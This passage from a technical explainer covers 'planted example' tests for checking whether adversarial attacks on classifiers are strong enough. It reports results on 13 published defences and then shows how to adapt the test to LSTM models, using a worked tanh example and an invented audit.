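They also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones. An attack that failed because of an overconfident softmax should then fail with the new layer too.

They applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, requiring a success rate of 95%, and eleven failed. In one case, the attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. The code had let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

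Moving the boundary between the new classes closer to the edge points makes the test harder, because it leaves a smaller target. For one defence, two weaker attacks found fewer planted examples as the target shrank, while a stronger attack kept finding all of them. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If random sampling then does about as well, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

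Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. In one, the test was too easy, with random points succeeding more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack pushed inputs away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test can't detect that fault, because the altered model always classifies the starting input correctly. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation.

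### Planting one in an LSTM

Many LSTM classifiers already have the right form, because the final hidden state supplies the features and a linear layer computes the logits. Zimmermann and colleagues tested image models, however. For an LSTM, the evaluator also has to decide where in the sequence to plant the example. If random changes affect the final state mainly through the late steps, an attack can pass the test without using the early gradients. The evaluator should therefore sample points that differ from the original only in an early block of steps.

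The earlier tanh unit, with its budget of 0.15, shows how this would work. If the inner points change the first input by at most 0.075, the final state stays at 0.859. An edge point that lowers the first input by 0.15 ends at −0.859, so a new last layer can easily separate that point from the inner ones. As before, the L2 attack on the whole sequence barely moves the final state, so it misses the planted example. Random changes to the first input alone would find it about one time in six.

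The evaluator should run the attack both on the whole sequence, as in the original evaluation, and on the early block alone. In the second run, the attack can't succeed by changing the late inputs. That run also exposes code that cuts off the gradient, because such code leaves the attack unable to change the early inputs at all.

Sometimes no change to the early steps will move the final state enough to separate the classes. The LSTM may not retain information from those steps, or the random changes may have cancelled out inside its gates. If they cancelled out, the block-wide shifts suggested earlier for PGD's starting points should work better. The evaluator should also check that the features differ by much more than rounding error. A linear layer with 64 inputs can separate almost any 65 points, however close together they are, so perfect separation alone doesn't show that the early steps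 matter.

Random edge points are also fairly easy to find, so an attack that finds them may still miss an example that requires several gates to open together. Successful examples from a transfer attack may be better ones to plant, because they include changes that random sampling would almost never produce.

In the invented audit, the 110 sequences that PGD missed already have known adversarial examples, so the evaluator can test an improved PGD on them without altering the model. The planted test is more useful for the 210 undecided sequences. If PGD finds early and late plants in nearly all of them and random sampling finds few, PGD's failure on the original model is better evidence of robustness. If PGD misses most of the plants, its failure on those sequences is no evidence that they are safe.
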